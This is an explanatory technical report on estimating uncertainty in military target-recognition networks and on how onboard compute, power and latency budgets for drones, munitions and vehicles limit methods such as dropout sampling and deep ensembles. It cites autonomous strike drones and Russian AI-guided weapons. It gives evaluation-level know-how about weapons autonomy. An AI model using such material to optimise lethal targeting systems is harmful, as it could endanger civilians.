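# Size, Weight and Power Limits on Uncertainty Estimation in Onboard Military Perception

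## How a recognition model signals that an object is unfamiliar

Uncertainty estimation estimates how far a user can rely on each output of a recognition model. In military perception, the model is usually a neural network that sorts images from a camera, thermal sensor or radar into types of object, such as a specific type of tank or truck, or a class of ship. When the network runs aboard a drone, munition or vehicle, the platform's size, weight and power (SWaP) limit the computing available for each image. The two best-known ways of estimating uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, multiply the computing per image, so evaluators of an onboard system have to judge whether a method that needs less computing would be good enough.

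A recognition model needs a way to signal that an object is unfamiliar because developers train it on a fixed collection of images, and in the field it meets objects outside that collection, such as a tractor, a bird or a vehicle that entered service last year. An object of a kind absent from the training data is an unfamiliar target, or "out-of-distribution" in the technical literature. Birds are a known nuisance for cameras that watch for hostile drones. According to *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles*, classifiers built for that job easily raise false detections on wildlife and attach no measure of uncertainty to them. Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) said that operators cannot always tell why a system takes an item for a tank and not a civilian, or how confident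 the system is. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, wrote that most vision systems in the field still came without any quantified uncertainty.

### Why a high score does not mean a familiar object

A classifier's last layer produces one number, a logit, for each class on its list. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive shares that sum to one. The share of class k is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. If the list holds only trucks, tanks and personnel carriers, an image of a combine harvester still gets shares for those three classes that sum to one. If its logits for truck, tank and carrier are 6, 1 and 0, the truck share is 99 percent. That figure only compares "truck" with "tank" and "carrier", so it does not show whether the harvester resembles the trucks in the training data.

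An extra class labelled "other" helps only partly, because its training images can sample only what the developers thought of. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that methods trained against a set of outlier images depend on the choice of images in the same way.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust a high softmax share. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Almost any input, if scaled up far enough, enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there.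 From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the scaling, and the largest softmax share approaches 1. For example, increasing two logits from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10 raises the top share from 73 percent to 99.995 percent. The proof shows how unjustified confidence can arise, but Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to images, because it needs unbounded inputs and pixel values have a ceiling.

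Good results with the softmax score on one set of unfamiliar vehicles are weak evidence that it will work on another. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) tested the score on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. Lee and Kim trained a network on five types, including the BMP2 and BTR70 armoured vehicles, and tested it on all ten. The highest softmax score separated the trained types fairly cleanly from the other five, which included the T72 tank and a ZIL truck. When they swapped the two groups, the separation was much worse, although the best threshold hardly changed.

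### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. A clear example is a sharp image of a vehicle type absent from the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. If smoke hides half of a truck so that it could equally be a carrier, training the model on more images of trucks and carriers will not remove the ambiguity.

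Moore gives the example of an enemy tank whose crew has changed its outline or camouflage. The resulting rise in uncertainty is epistemic, and the remedy is to collect new images of the tank, label them and retrain the model. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as either, depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, Moore does not count a poor-quality image as aleatoric, but blur fits the definition if the camera is treated as fixed.

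Both kinds of uncertainty can flatten the softmax output, so a 50/50 split between truck and carrier could mean either that smoke obscured the object or that the training data included too little like it. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles distinguish the two causes by producing several outputs for one image and comparing them.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout began as a training aid. At each training step the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. Their procedure runs as follows:

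1. Train the network with dropout in the ordinary way.
2. In use, put the same image through the network T times, zeroing a fresh random selection of units each time. Each run from input to output is one forward pass.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Read the uncertainty from the spread of the T outputs.

A Bayesian neural network holds a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates such a network. Each pass with a random selection of units switched off then amounts to one draw from that distribution. They tested a network that reads handwritten digits on an image of a "1" rotated step by step through twelve positions. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For a middle image, a single pass could give the wrong digit a score close to 1,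 but the scores from a hundred passes were scattered over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth figures for another experiment but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The method has since been applied to military objects. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) treats high variance across passes as high uncertainty about a mine or a piece of unexploded ordnance.

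A deep ensemble replaces the one perturbed network with several complete ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

1. Choose the number of networks, M; their default is 5.
2. Give each network different random starting weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole dataset, shuffled differently, with a loss that rewards honest probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies. Adding slightly perturbed training images is optional.
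4. In use, run the image through all M networks and average their probabilities.

Training each network on a different random resample of the data made the results worse, although this method is common with other kinds of ensemble. Each resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct images, and deep networks do better with more data.

Separately trained networks differ most on unfamiliar objects because the training data pull them all towards the same answers on trained types but do little to constrain their answers elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg add that networks with different starting weights reach distinct solutions, whereas the variants that dropout produces all lie close to a single one, so dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. In the original experiments, which fit this account, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on digits and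 tested on letters. As they added networks, the ensemble's uncertainty about the letters rose much faster than that of dropout with the same number of passes, and dropout still labelled some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble was weakest on the letter I, which looks like a 1 and on which its members agreed most.

Both methods need several forward passes per image. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls this repeated sampling particularly challenging on embedded, energy-constrained systems. Single-pass methods are meant to avoid this difficulty by deriving a score from one forward pass.

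### The disagreement score

The first step in comparing the outputs is to average them. If member m gives the probabilities p_m, the combined prediction is

p̄ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M) / M.

For Monte Carlo dropout the T passes take the place of the M members. The second ingredient is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) ln p(k), summed over the classes k.

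Entropy is 0 when one class has the whole probability. It is highest when all classes share equally, which for two classes gives ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The disagreement score is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members:

disagreement = H(p̄) − [H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)] / M.

Gillis and Trappenberg set out the usual interpretation, in which H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, the mean entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two, known in statistics as mutual information, is the epistemic part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of the divergences between each member and the average, which equals M times the mutual information.

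Two members and two classes, truck and carrier, are enough to see it work.

| Member A (truck/carrier) | Member B (truck/carrier) | Average | Entropy of average | Mean entropy of members | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

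If both ensemble members give 50/50, disagreement is 0. Their matching outputs indicate an ambiguous image, as with the truck in smoke. If one gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, disagreement is about 0.64 nats, but the average is still 50/50, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases. Only the second case points to missing knowledge, because two networks trained on the same data have given confident and opposite answers.

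The last two rows show the score's limits. Members at 60/40 and 40/60 predict different classes, yet the score barely rises. Gillis and Trappenberg report the recognised criticism that this measure can understate epistemic uncertainty when the members' outputs are diffuse but distinct. When both members give an unfamiliar vehicle 99 percent "truck", the score is 0 and nothing distinguishes the vehicle from a real truck. The letter I was an example of this.

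### Measuring whether the signal works

How hard it is to detect an unfamiliar object depends on how closely it resembles the classes the network was trained on. Near unfamiliar objects resemble those classes, while far ones clearly differ from all of them. For a network trained on trucks, another model of truck is near and a fishing boat is far. Benchmarks define these terms differently. *MultiOOD* (2024) calls held-out classes from the same dataset near and classes from a different dataset far, and treats near cases as harder. *DisCoPatch* (2025) defines near as a slight difference in meaning and has a separate category for corrupted images of familiar classes, which would cover a familiar tank in snow. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) notes that recent studies treat the difference as continuous. An evaluator therefore needs to know which vehicles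 a "near" result is based on.

The most common summary figure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If a model was trained on trucks but not tractors, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a random tractor scores as more uncertain than a random truck nine times in ten.

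Plain softmax sometimes scores well on AUROC. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a network on five vehicle types from a set of eight, civilian and military, and held out the other three. Softmax reached an AUROC of 0.95 on visible images and 0.92 on thermal ones with all ranges combined, and 0.90 and 0.86 at 3,000 metres alone. Softmax did much worse on radar images of ships. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, held out cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels in turn on two datasets. In three of the six tests, the best softmax result among six pretrained networks was below 0.5, with a low of 0.42, which means that softmax tended to assign higher confidence to unknown ships than to known ones. Monte Carlo dropout stayed between 0.49 and 0.52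 throughout, but Awais and colleagues applied dropout only in a small classifier on top of a frozen network, a low-compute version of the method from which they expected weak results.

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a fielded system uses only one. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar objects wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar objects correctly flagged. Suppose a model was trained on trucks but not tractors. A 5 percent false-alarm rate means it flags 5 of every 100 trucks, and a 60 percent detection rate means it flags 60 of every 100 tractors. Each rate means little without the other. If a sensor sees 1,000 vehicles of familiar types and 20 of unfamiliar types, these rates yield 50 false flags and 12 correct ones.

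Papers often report the same trade-off under a confusing name, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate." *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, counts familiar inputs as the positives, so its false positives are unfamiliar objects that pass as familiar. A value of 40 percent means that the detector catches 60 percent of unfamiliar objects and falsely flags 5 percent of familiar ones. The benchmark's successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), reports this rate beside AUROC because the rate describes performance at one specific threshold.

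That threshold is hard to choose. Lee and Kim observe that designers usually tune it on a few test samples and that it becomes less accurate as new unfamiliar types appear. Setting it on familiar images alone fixes the false-alarm rate as long as familiar vehicles look as they did in the test, but the detection rate still depends on what appears in front of the sensor.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model labels 100 vehicles "truck" at 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them are trucks. A common measure of calibration groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Engineers can often repair calibration by rescaling the model's outputs using a held-out set of familiar images, but Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this does not make the model sensitive to unfamiliar ones. A model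 can be well calibrated on the kinds of trucks it was trained on and still label a harvester it has never seen a truck at 99 percent confidence.

### What a flag is for

When an object is flagged as unfamiliar, the system can withhold the type label and report an unknown vehicle, or it can refer the image to a person. Gal and Ghahramani proposed referring uncertain inputs to a human, for example when a post office sorts mail. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a rule that accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person or a simpler model. On a mixture of digits and letters, dropout had low accuracy even on its most confident predictions, while the ensemble was much more accurate.

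Each referral takes someone's time, so a high false-alarm rate soon wears out the people who answer the flags. Referral also needs a working link, and the Army Research Laboratory lists disrupted communications among the expected operating conditions for its systems. Without a link, the system can only withhold the label. In Moore's scheme, flagged images later show which objects to photograph, label and add to the next training set.

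## Setting the computing budget for drones, munitions and vehicles

The recognition model usually shares the onboard computer with other tasks, so whether a platform can run five networks or ten forward passes per image depends on how much computing capacity is left. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes US Army software that lets a small drone search an area, detect targets and follow them. A drone without a pilot also has to navigate. An evaluator therefore writes down the computing budget before comparing methods, because nearly every method seems practical on a developer's workstation.

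### What goes into the budget

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a drone system that flew in Sweden in January 2026. Scaleout, a Swedish software company, ran the system on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a computer module measuring 70 by 45 millimetres. The recognition model was YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest of a widely used family of object detectors. At 30 frames a second and an airspeed of roughly 20 metres per second, the engineers needed a delay of 30 milliseconds or less, and the system sustained about 30 milliseconds. The drone also estimated each object's position, ranked the targets, flew to the last known location of a target it had lost, and steered.

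Time per frame is the easiest part of the budget to work out. At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. If the detector takes 30 milliseconds, about 3 are left for an uncertainty check, a tenth of the time for one detector run. If every pass takes as long as the first, running five such networks in a row would take 150 milliseconds, and ten dropout passes would take 300.

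That estimate may be too pessimistic because it treats the chip as busy for the whole 30 milliseconds. Copying images and sorting detections add to latency, the time between an input and its answer, but may leave the graphics processor idle. An evaluator should ask for both latency and throughput, the number of passes the chip can complete each second, measured with all the other tasks running.

Dividing power by frame rate gives the energy available per frame. At 15 watts and 30 frames a second, all the tasks on the chip share half a joule per frame. The Orin Nano has power settings from 7 to 25 watts, and its advertised speed applies to the highest, so the budget should list the power setting as well as the module.

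Memory limits how many networks the computer can hold at once. A network with 25 million weights, at one byte each, takes 25 megabytes. Five of them take 125 megabytes, less than 2 percent of the Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes, although the operating system, camera images and stored maps need room too. For small detectors, time and power are usually tighter limits than memory, but memory becomes the tighter limit on very small chips or with very large models.

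Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat. If the casing cannot shed it, the chip slows down to avoid overheating, and a method that met its deadline at the start of a flight may miss it later. The Swedish test took place at −18 °C, which helps cooling, so the 30-millisecond figure may not hold in a hot climate.

The last item in the budget is unit cost. NVIDIA cut the price of the Orin Nano developer kit to $249. If an uncertainty method needs the next more powerful module, the buyer pays the difference on every platform, so an extra $100 each adds $1 million to an order of 10,000.

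### Turning delay into distance

Delays are easier for a commander or a safety board to understand in metres than in milliseconds. The distance a platform covers while it waits for an answer is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds is 2 metres. The Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, is at the fast end, with a top speed of 500 km/h according to Ukraine's defence intelligence (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components*).

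| Platform speed | 30 ms (one pass) | 100 ms | 300 ms (ten passes in a row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, 10 m/s | 0.3 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| Small drone, 20 m/s | 0.6 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Jet-powered drone, 139 m/s | 4.2 m | 13.9 m | 41.7 m |

Scaleout reports that its drone located targets to within 1 to 2 metres after combining several detections. An uncorrected delay of 100 milliseconds would by itself cause a position error that large.

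The flag for an unfamiliar object can sometimes have a later deadline than the label. Steering depends on every frame, but the flag only has to arrive before a person or system acts on the label. If that leaves half a second, the drone travels 10 metres before the flag arrives, and a ten-pass check can run twice a second. This adds 20 passes a second to the detector's 30, whereas ten passes on every frame would come to 300 a second. The budget should therefore state separate deadlines for the label and the flag.

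### How the limits bind on each platform

On a small drone, the battery and payload capacity limit the computing budget. Endurance is the battery's energy divided by the total power draw, so the effect of a bigger computer depends on how much power the motors use. With a 100 watt-hour battery, a multirotor that needs 300 watts to stay up flies for 20 minutes, and adding 10 watts of computing shortens the flight by about 40 seconds. A small fixed-wing aircraft that cruises on 50 watts flies for two hours on the same battery, and adding 10 watts shortens its flight by 20 minutes. A larger heat sink also adds weight, which makes the motors draw more power.

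An expendable munition flies once and often briefly, so energy matters less and unit cost matters more. High speed also leaves less time between first detecting an object and the last moment a flag could change anything. The flag has fewer uses because the images are lost with the munition unless a link sends them back. Without a link, the evaluator mainly has to check that the system withholds the label in time.

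A ground vehicle has an engine to supply electricity and can carry a heavier computer than a drone can, but the computer runs for hours, often in a box sealed against dust and water that also traps heat. A vehicle also tends to have more sensors. NVIDIA's AGX Orin modules, which are larger modules from the same family as the Orin Nano, accept up to six cameras directly. Six cameras at 30 frames a second produce 180 images a second, which leaves 5.6 milliseconds for each. The rugged AGX Orin has 3.7 times the advertised speed of the Orin Nano, so with six cameras it has less computing per image than a drone's Orin Nano with one. Repeated passes may therefore not fit even on a vehicle's larger computer.

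### Computers on the market in 2026

The table lists classes of computer from smallest to largest. The Jetson figures come from the manufacturer, NVIDIA, except for the Orin Nano 2's power range. That comes from *What Is NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2?*, a page by Premio, which sells industrial computers. The microcontroller row gives typical orders of magnitude for single-chip computers like those in autopilots and motor controllers.

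| Class | Advertised speed | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (typical) | below 1 TOPS | up to a few MB | below 1 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 67 TOPS | 8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 (due first half of 2027) | 78 TOPS | 8 GB | 15–40 W |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 157 TOPS | 16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 275 TOPS | 64 GB | 15–60 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial (rugged) | 248 TOPS | 64 GB, error-correcting | 15–75 W |
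| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2,070 TFLOPS at 4 bits | 128 GB | 40–130 W |

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. The advertised values assume a "sparse" network, in which enough of the weights are zero, in a fixed pattern, for the chip to skip half the work. For ordinary "dense" networks, *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super* gives 33 TOPS for the Orin Nano and 78 for the Orin NX, about half the advertised values. Thor's figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers, while the Orin figures count operations on 8-bit numbers, so dividing one by the other overestimates Thor's speed advantage for any network that needs 8-bit precision.

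Military vehicles also use plug-in boards built to rugged standards such as VPX. Military Embedded Systems reported in July 2026 that Abaco had released a VPX computer for AI at the tactical edge.

### What is known to fly

The Swedish drone took part in Winter Demo 2026, an event held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, according to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*. It drew wider attention in September through reports such as Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) and Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, describes how the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission, and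 a pilot stood by with a working link to the drone but did not intervene.

Scaleout lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the system's three target types. An evaluator would want to know whether the engineering vehicle stood in for one of these or had its own class in the training data.

For each detection, the software recorded a class, a box around the object, a confidence score and the time. The confidence score determined how much each detection counted towards the estimated position, and it had to pass a threshold before the drone resumed pursuit of a target it had lost. Scaleout describes no separate check for unfamiliar objects, and the confidence score cannot replace one.

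Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson Orin modules in four families of Russian weapon, by the count in DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026):

- The V2U attack drone carries a Chinese-built Leetop A203 computer with a Jetson Orin, as Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* relates from a report by Ukrainian military intelligence. According to DroneXL, the V2U compares camera images with stored terrain to fly through satellite jamming.
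- A version of the Shahed-136 shot down near Sumy also held a Jetson Orin, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136*.
- The S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile held an Orin NX 16GB, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.
- The Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, is the most recent.

A Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) relies on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station, where it was to choose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded. The deaths followed a navigation failure, so they are not evidence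 that the model mistook one object for another.

The evidence for the computer is fairly strong, though much of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two similar drones that had not exploded, and NVIDIA confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

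The officials also said the module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and held both terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had learned to attack. If so, navigation and recognition shared one small computer, as on the Swedish drone. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the weapon was trained in virtual reality. Real scenes differ from virtual training images, even when they contain objects the model has learned to recognize.

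The hardware found in the missile is weaker evidence of AI use. Ukraine's defence intelligence said only that the module "may indicate" it, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

The computing modules described in these reports draw about 7 to 40 watts, and the Molniya's costs a few hundred dollars. The reports do not establish whether any of the modules ran an uncertainty check.

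### Why a remote server cannot do the check

A drone could in principle send its images to a larger computer on the ground, which would run a full ensemble and flag uncertain detections. The drone would not have to run the ensemble itself, but the check would depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Jamming is most likely near hostile forces, where decoys and unfamiliar vehicles are also likely, so the check would tend to be unavailable where it was most needed. Even a working link would add a round-trip delay.

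Designers on several sides no longer rely on a communications link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russian autopilots intended to work under jamming without satellite navigation or contact with a pilot. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. Andreas Hellander of Scaleout said in an interview for Collins's *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection* (2026) that resilience "comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity".

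Some drones trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The Institute reports that both Russia and Ukraine turned to them in 2024 and early 2025 after difficulties with machine learning at the front. A fibre could carry images to a server for processing, but it adds weight and limits where the drone can go.

Work that can wait is easier to move off the platform. The Swedish drone stored its detections and passed them on when a link was available. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) describes software that trains models on rugged servers, command vehicles or laptops. Flagged images can therefore be used for retraining hours later, but the onboard computer has to flag them.

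### Whether faster chips will remove the problem

Computing budgets may loosen as chips improve, and an ensemble too slow for today's module might run easily on its successor. NVIDIA's figures give this some support. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the Orin Nano 2 would double its predecessor's inference performance, and would need 40 percent less power for the same performance. JetsonHacks' *Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026) gives that reduction as 25 watts to 15. NVIDIA also says Thor has over 7.5 times the computing performance of the AGX Orin and 3.5 times its energy efficiency.

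For a platform with a fixed power supply, the relevant figure is efficiency. Using 40 percent less power for the same work allows 1.67 times as many passes per joule, which is not enough to run two networks in place of one, let alone five. Thor's 3.5-fold efficiency gain is also too small for five. The 7.5-fold figure appears to come from dividing 2,070 by 275, which compares 4-bit operations with 8-bit ones. The T5000 needs at least 40 watts, more than the Orin Nano's maximum. A smaller Thor module, the T3000, is due in early 2027 and will need about half the T5000's power, according to NVIDIA.

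If two successive hardware generations each improved energy efficiency by a factor of 3.5, the combined gain would be about 12-fold. That would be enough to run ten dropout passes on the energy that one pass uses today, provided that the recognition network stays the same size.

Onboard models are usually expected to grow. NVIDIA presents the Orin Nano 2 as a computer for language models and models that combine language with vision. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* says it can run models with tens of billions of parameters. That seems too high, since 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each take 10 gigabytes and the module has 8. Even a model half that size would take 5 gigabytes and leave no room for a second copy. For Thor, NVIDIA offers a model with 4 billion parameters, which takes 4 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Five copies would take 20 gigabytes, more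 than the 16 on the T2000, the smallest Thor module. A deep ensemble of models like these would run out of memory before speed became an issue.

These examples come from general robotics and a chip vendor, so they show what the market expects more than what military recognition needs. The Swedish system worked with a very small detector, and a developer who ran that detector on a faster module would have spare processing time.

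Developers often use spare computing capacity for things other than uncertainty estimation. In NVIDIA's customer stories, two robot makers and a supplier saved up to 15 gigabytes of memory and used the saving to move from a 64-gigabyte module to a 32-gigabyte one. A traffic company cut its memory use by 30 percent, which made room for more AI features. A munitions buyer under pressure to keep unit cost down has the same reasons to choose the cheaper module. Faster chips will help uncertainty estimation only if the requirement reserves a set number of milliseconds and watts for it and bars the developer from using them for a larger detector.

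New chips also take time to reach the field. The module in the Monokhrom missile dates from March 2025, according to DroneXL, but the model went on sale in 2023. NVIDIA has extended the product life of its current Orin Nano and Orin NX modules through 2032.

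## Counting the cost of repeated passes

An evaluator can use measurements of a single forward pass to estimate the time, energy and memory that dropout or an ensemble would need. The arithmetic is simple, and its results mostly match published measurements on embedded computers.

### The cost formulas

Suppose one pass through a network takes time t and energy e. It also requires memory w for the network's weights and memory a for its activations, the results that each layer computes for the next.

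| Method | Time | Energy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | t | e | w + a |
| T dropout passes in a row | T × t | T × e | w + a |
| T dropout passes as one batch | between t and T × t | up to T × e | w + T × a |
| M ensemble members in a row | M × t | M × e | M × w + a |
| M ensemble members at once | between t and M × t | up to M × e | M × w + M × a |

Producing the label already takes one pass, so the uncertainty estimate adds T − 1 passes with dropout, or M − 1 with an ensemble. If the developer takes the label from a separate pass with dropout turned off, the estimate adds all T passes.

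Each dropout pass switches off a new random selection of units. This changes the input to every later layer, so the computer has to recompute those layers. Switching a unit off doesn't usually save any work, because the chip multiplies by zero as it would by any other number. The weights stay the same from pass to pass, so the computer needs to store only one set, and the software can discard each random selection after using it.

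The M members of an ensemble share no weights, so the computer must hold M sets in memory or load them in turn from storage for every image, which is much slower. Training also takes M times as much computation, but it happens on the developer's machines and does not count against the onboard limits.

For object detectors, the formulas leave out the step of matching boxes between passes. Each pass produces its own list of boxes, and the software has to work out which ones refer to the same object before it can compare them. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detection, grouped the boxes with a clustering algorithm and found this difficult in crowded scenes. Both dropout and ensembles gave less accurate detections and worse uncertainty estimates there than single-pass methods.

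### Measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin

In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) measured the resources both methods use on a Jetson AGX Orin set to its 30-watt mode. The figures were a baseline for their own method, which uses fewer resources and compares successive views of a scene. They tested two networks that estimate depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the image. One is built on ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, and the other is FastDepth, a lightweight design.

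| | Time | Energy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-based network, one pass | 27 ms | about 206 mJ | 138 MB |
| Added by a ten-member ensemble | 252 ms | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| Added by ten dropout samples | – | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB |
| FastDepth, one pass | 12 ms | about 68 mJ | 16 MB |
| Added by a ten-member ensemble | 112 ms | 608 mJ | 143 MB |

Each one-pass energy is the ensemble's added energy divided by nine, the number of extra passes. For the larger network, the formulas predict an extra 243 milliseconds, which is 4 percent too low, and an extra 1,245 megabytes, which is exact.

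The ensemble takes 279 milliseconds per image, which allows about 3.6 frames a second instead of 37. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 5.6 metres between results. At 30 frames a second and the same energy per frame, the uncertainty estimate alone would need 1.857 joules × 30, or about 56 watts. That is nearly double the board's power setting, and the chip would also have to run about eight times faster. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute all of the ensemble's energy to the graphics processor, so the rest of the board would add to the total.

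An ensemble of FastDepth networks would run at about 8 frames a second, compared with 83 for a single network, and producing its uncertainty estimate at 30 frames a second would need about 18 watts. Repeated passes take less time and energy on a smaller network, but still ten times as much as a single pass.

Checking only some frames helps more with FastDepth than with the larger network. At 30 frames a second, the larger network's ordinary passes take 810 milliseconds of every second, and the remaining 190 milliseconds are not enough for one 252-millisecond check. FastDepth's ordinary passes take 360 milliseconds, which leaves time for five checks a second. Those checks use about 3 watts.

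These figures should roughly carry over to recognition, because they depend on the arithmetic in the network and not on what its output means. A depth network has extra layers that produce a value for every pixel, so a classifier with the same base would need somewhat less computation. But the test images were only 224 by 224 pixels. A detector looking for small, distant vehicles may need 640 by 640, which means about eight times as many pixels and, for this kind of network, about eight times the computation.

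*Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a similar pass time on another task. Its network, which compares images from before and after a disaster, took 25.6 milliseconds per pass on the same type of board, also in 30-watt mode. It drew 12.5 watts, so each pass used about 320 millijoules and ten would use about 3.2 joules.

Dropout saved memory but gave a much weaker uncertainty estimate than the ensemble. Sudhakar and colleagues tested the larger network on indoor scenes from a dataset it had not trained on. By one measure, calibration error was 0.17 for the ensemble and 0.24 for dropout. It was also 0.24 for a single network trained to estimate the noise in its own predictions. That estimate added only 10 millijoules per image, while ten dropout samples added about 185 times as much energy for almost no improvement. The result may not hold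 for other designs, since they applied dropout only in the decoder, the later part of the network. The test also covered only errors in distance, not the detection of unfamiliar objects.

### When a batch hides the delay

The measured 252 milliseconds is close to what nine passes in a row would take. A graphics processor can sometimes take less time by running several passes together as a batch. A small network working on one image may leave many of the processor's hundreds or thousands of arithmetic units idle, and a batch can use more of them. The processor also takes a little time to start each operation, and a batch starts each operation once for all its passes. For dropout, the batch consists of T copies of the same image, each with its own selection of switched-off network units.

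Batching helps less once the chip is busy. *A-GHOST* (2026), which describes a system for streaming data to graphics processors at high rates, reports the usual pattern, in which small batches finish quickly but leave the processor underused. Larger batches process more items per second until the rate levels off, while the delay for each batch keeps growing.

*Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that a robot-control model on a Jetson Orin took 310 milliseconds for one run, 464 for a batch of ten and 677 for a batch of twenty. Ten runs together therefore took only 1.5 times as long as one. Each item in the batch was a candidate sequence of movements for the robot, and the model may share some work between candidates. A recognition network that has to repeat every layer could gain less from batching.

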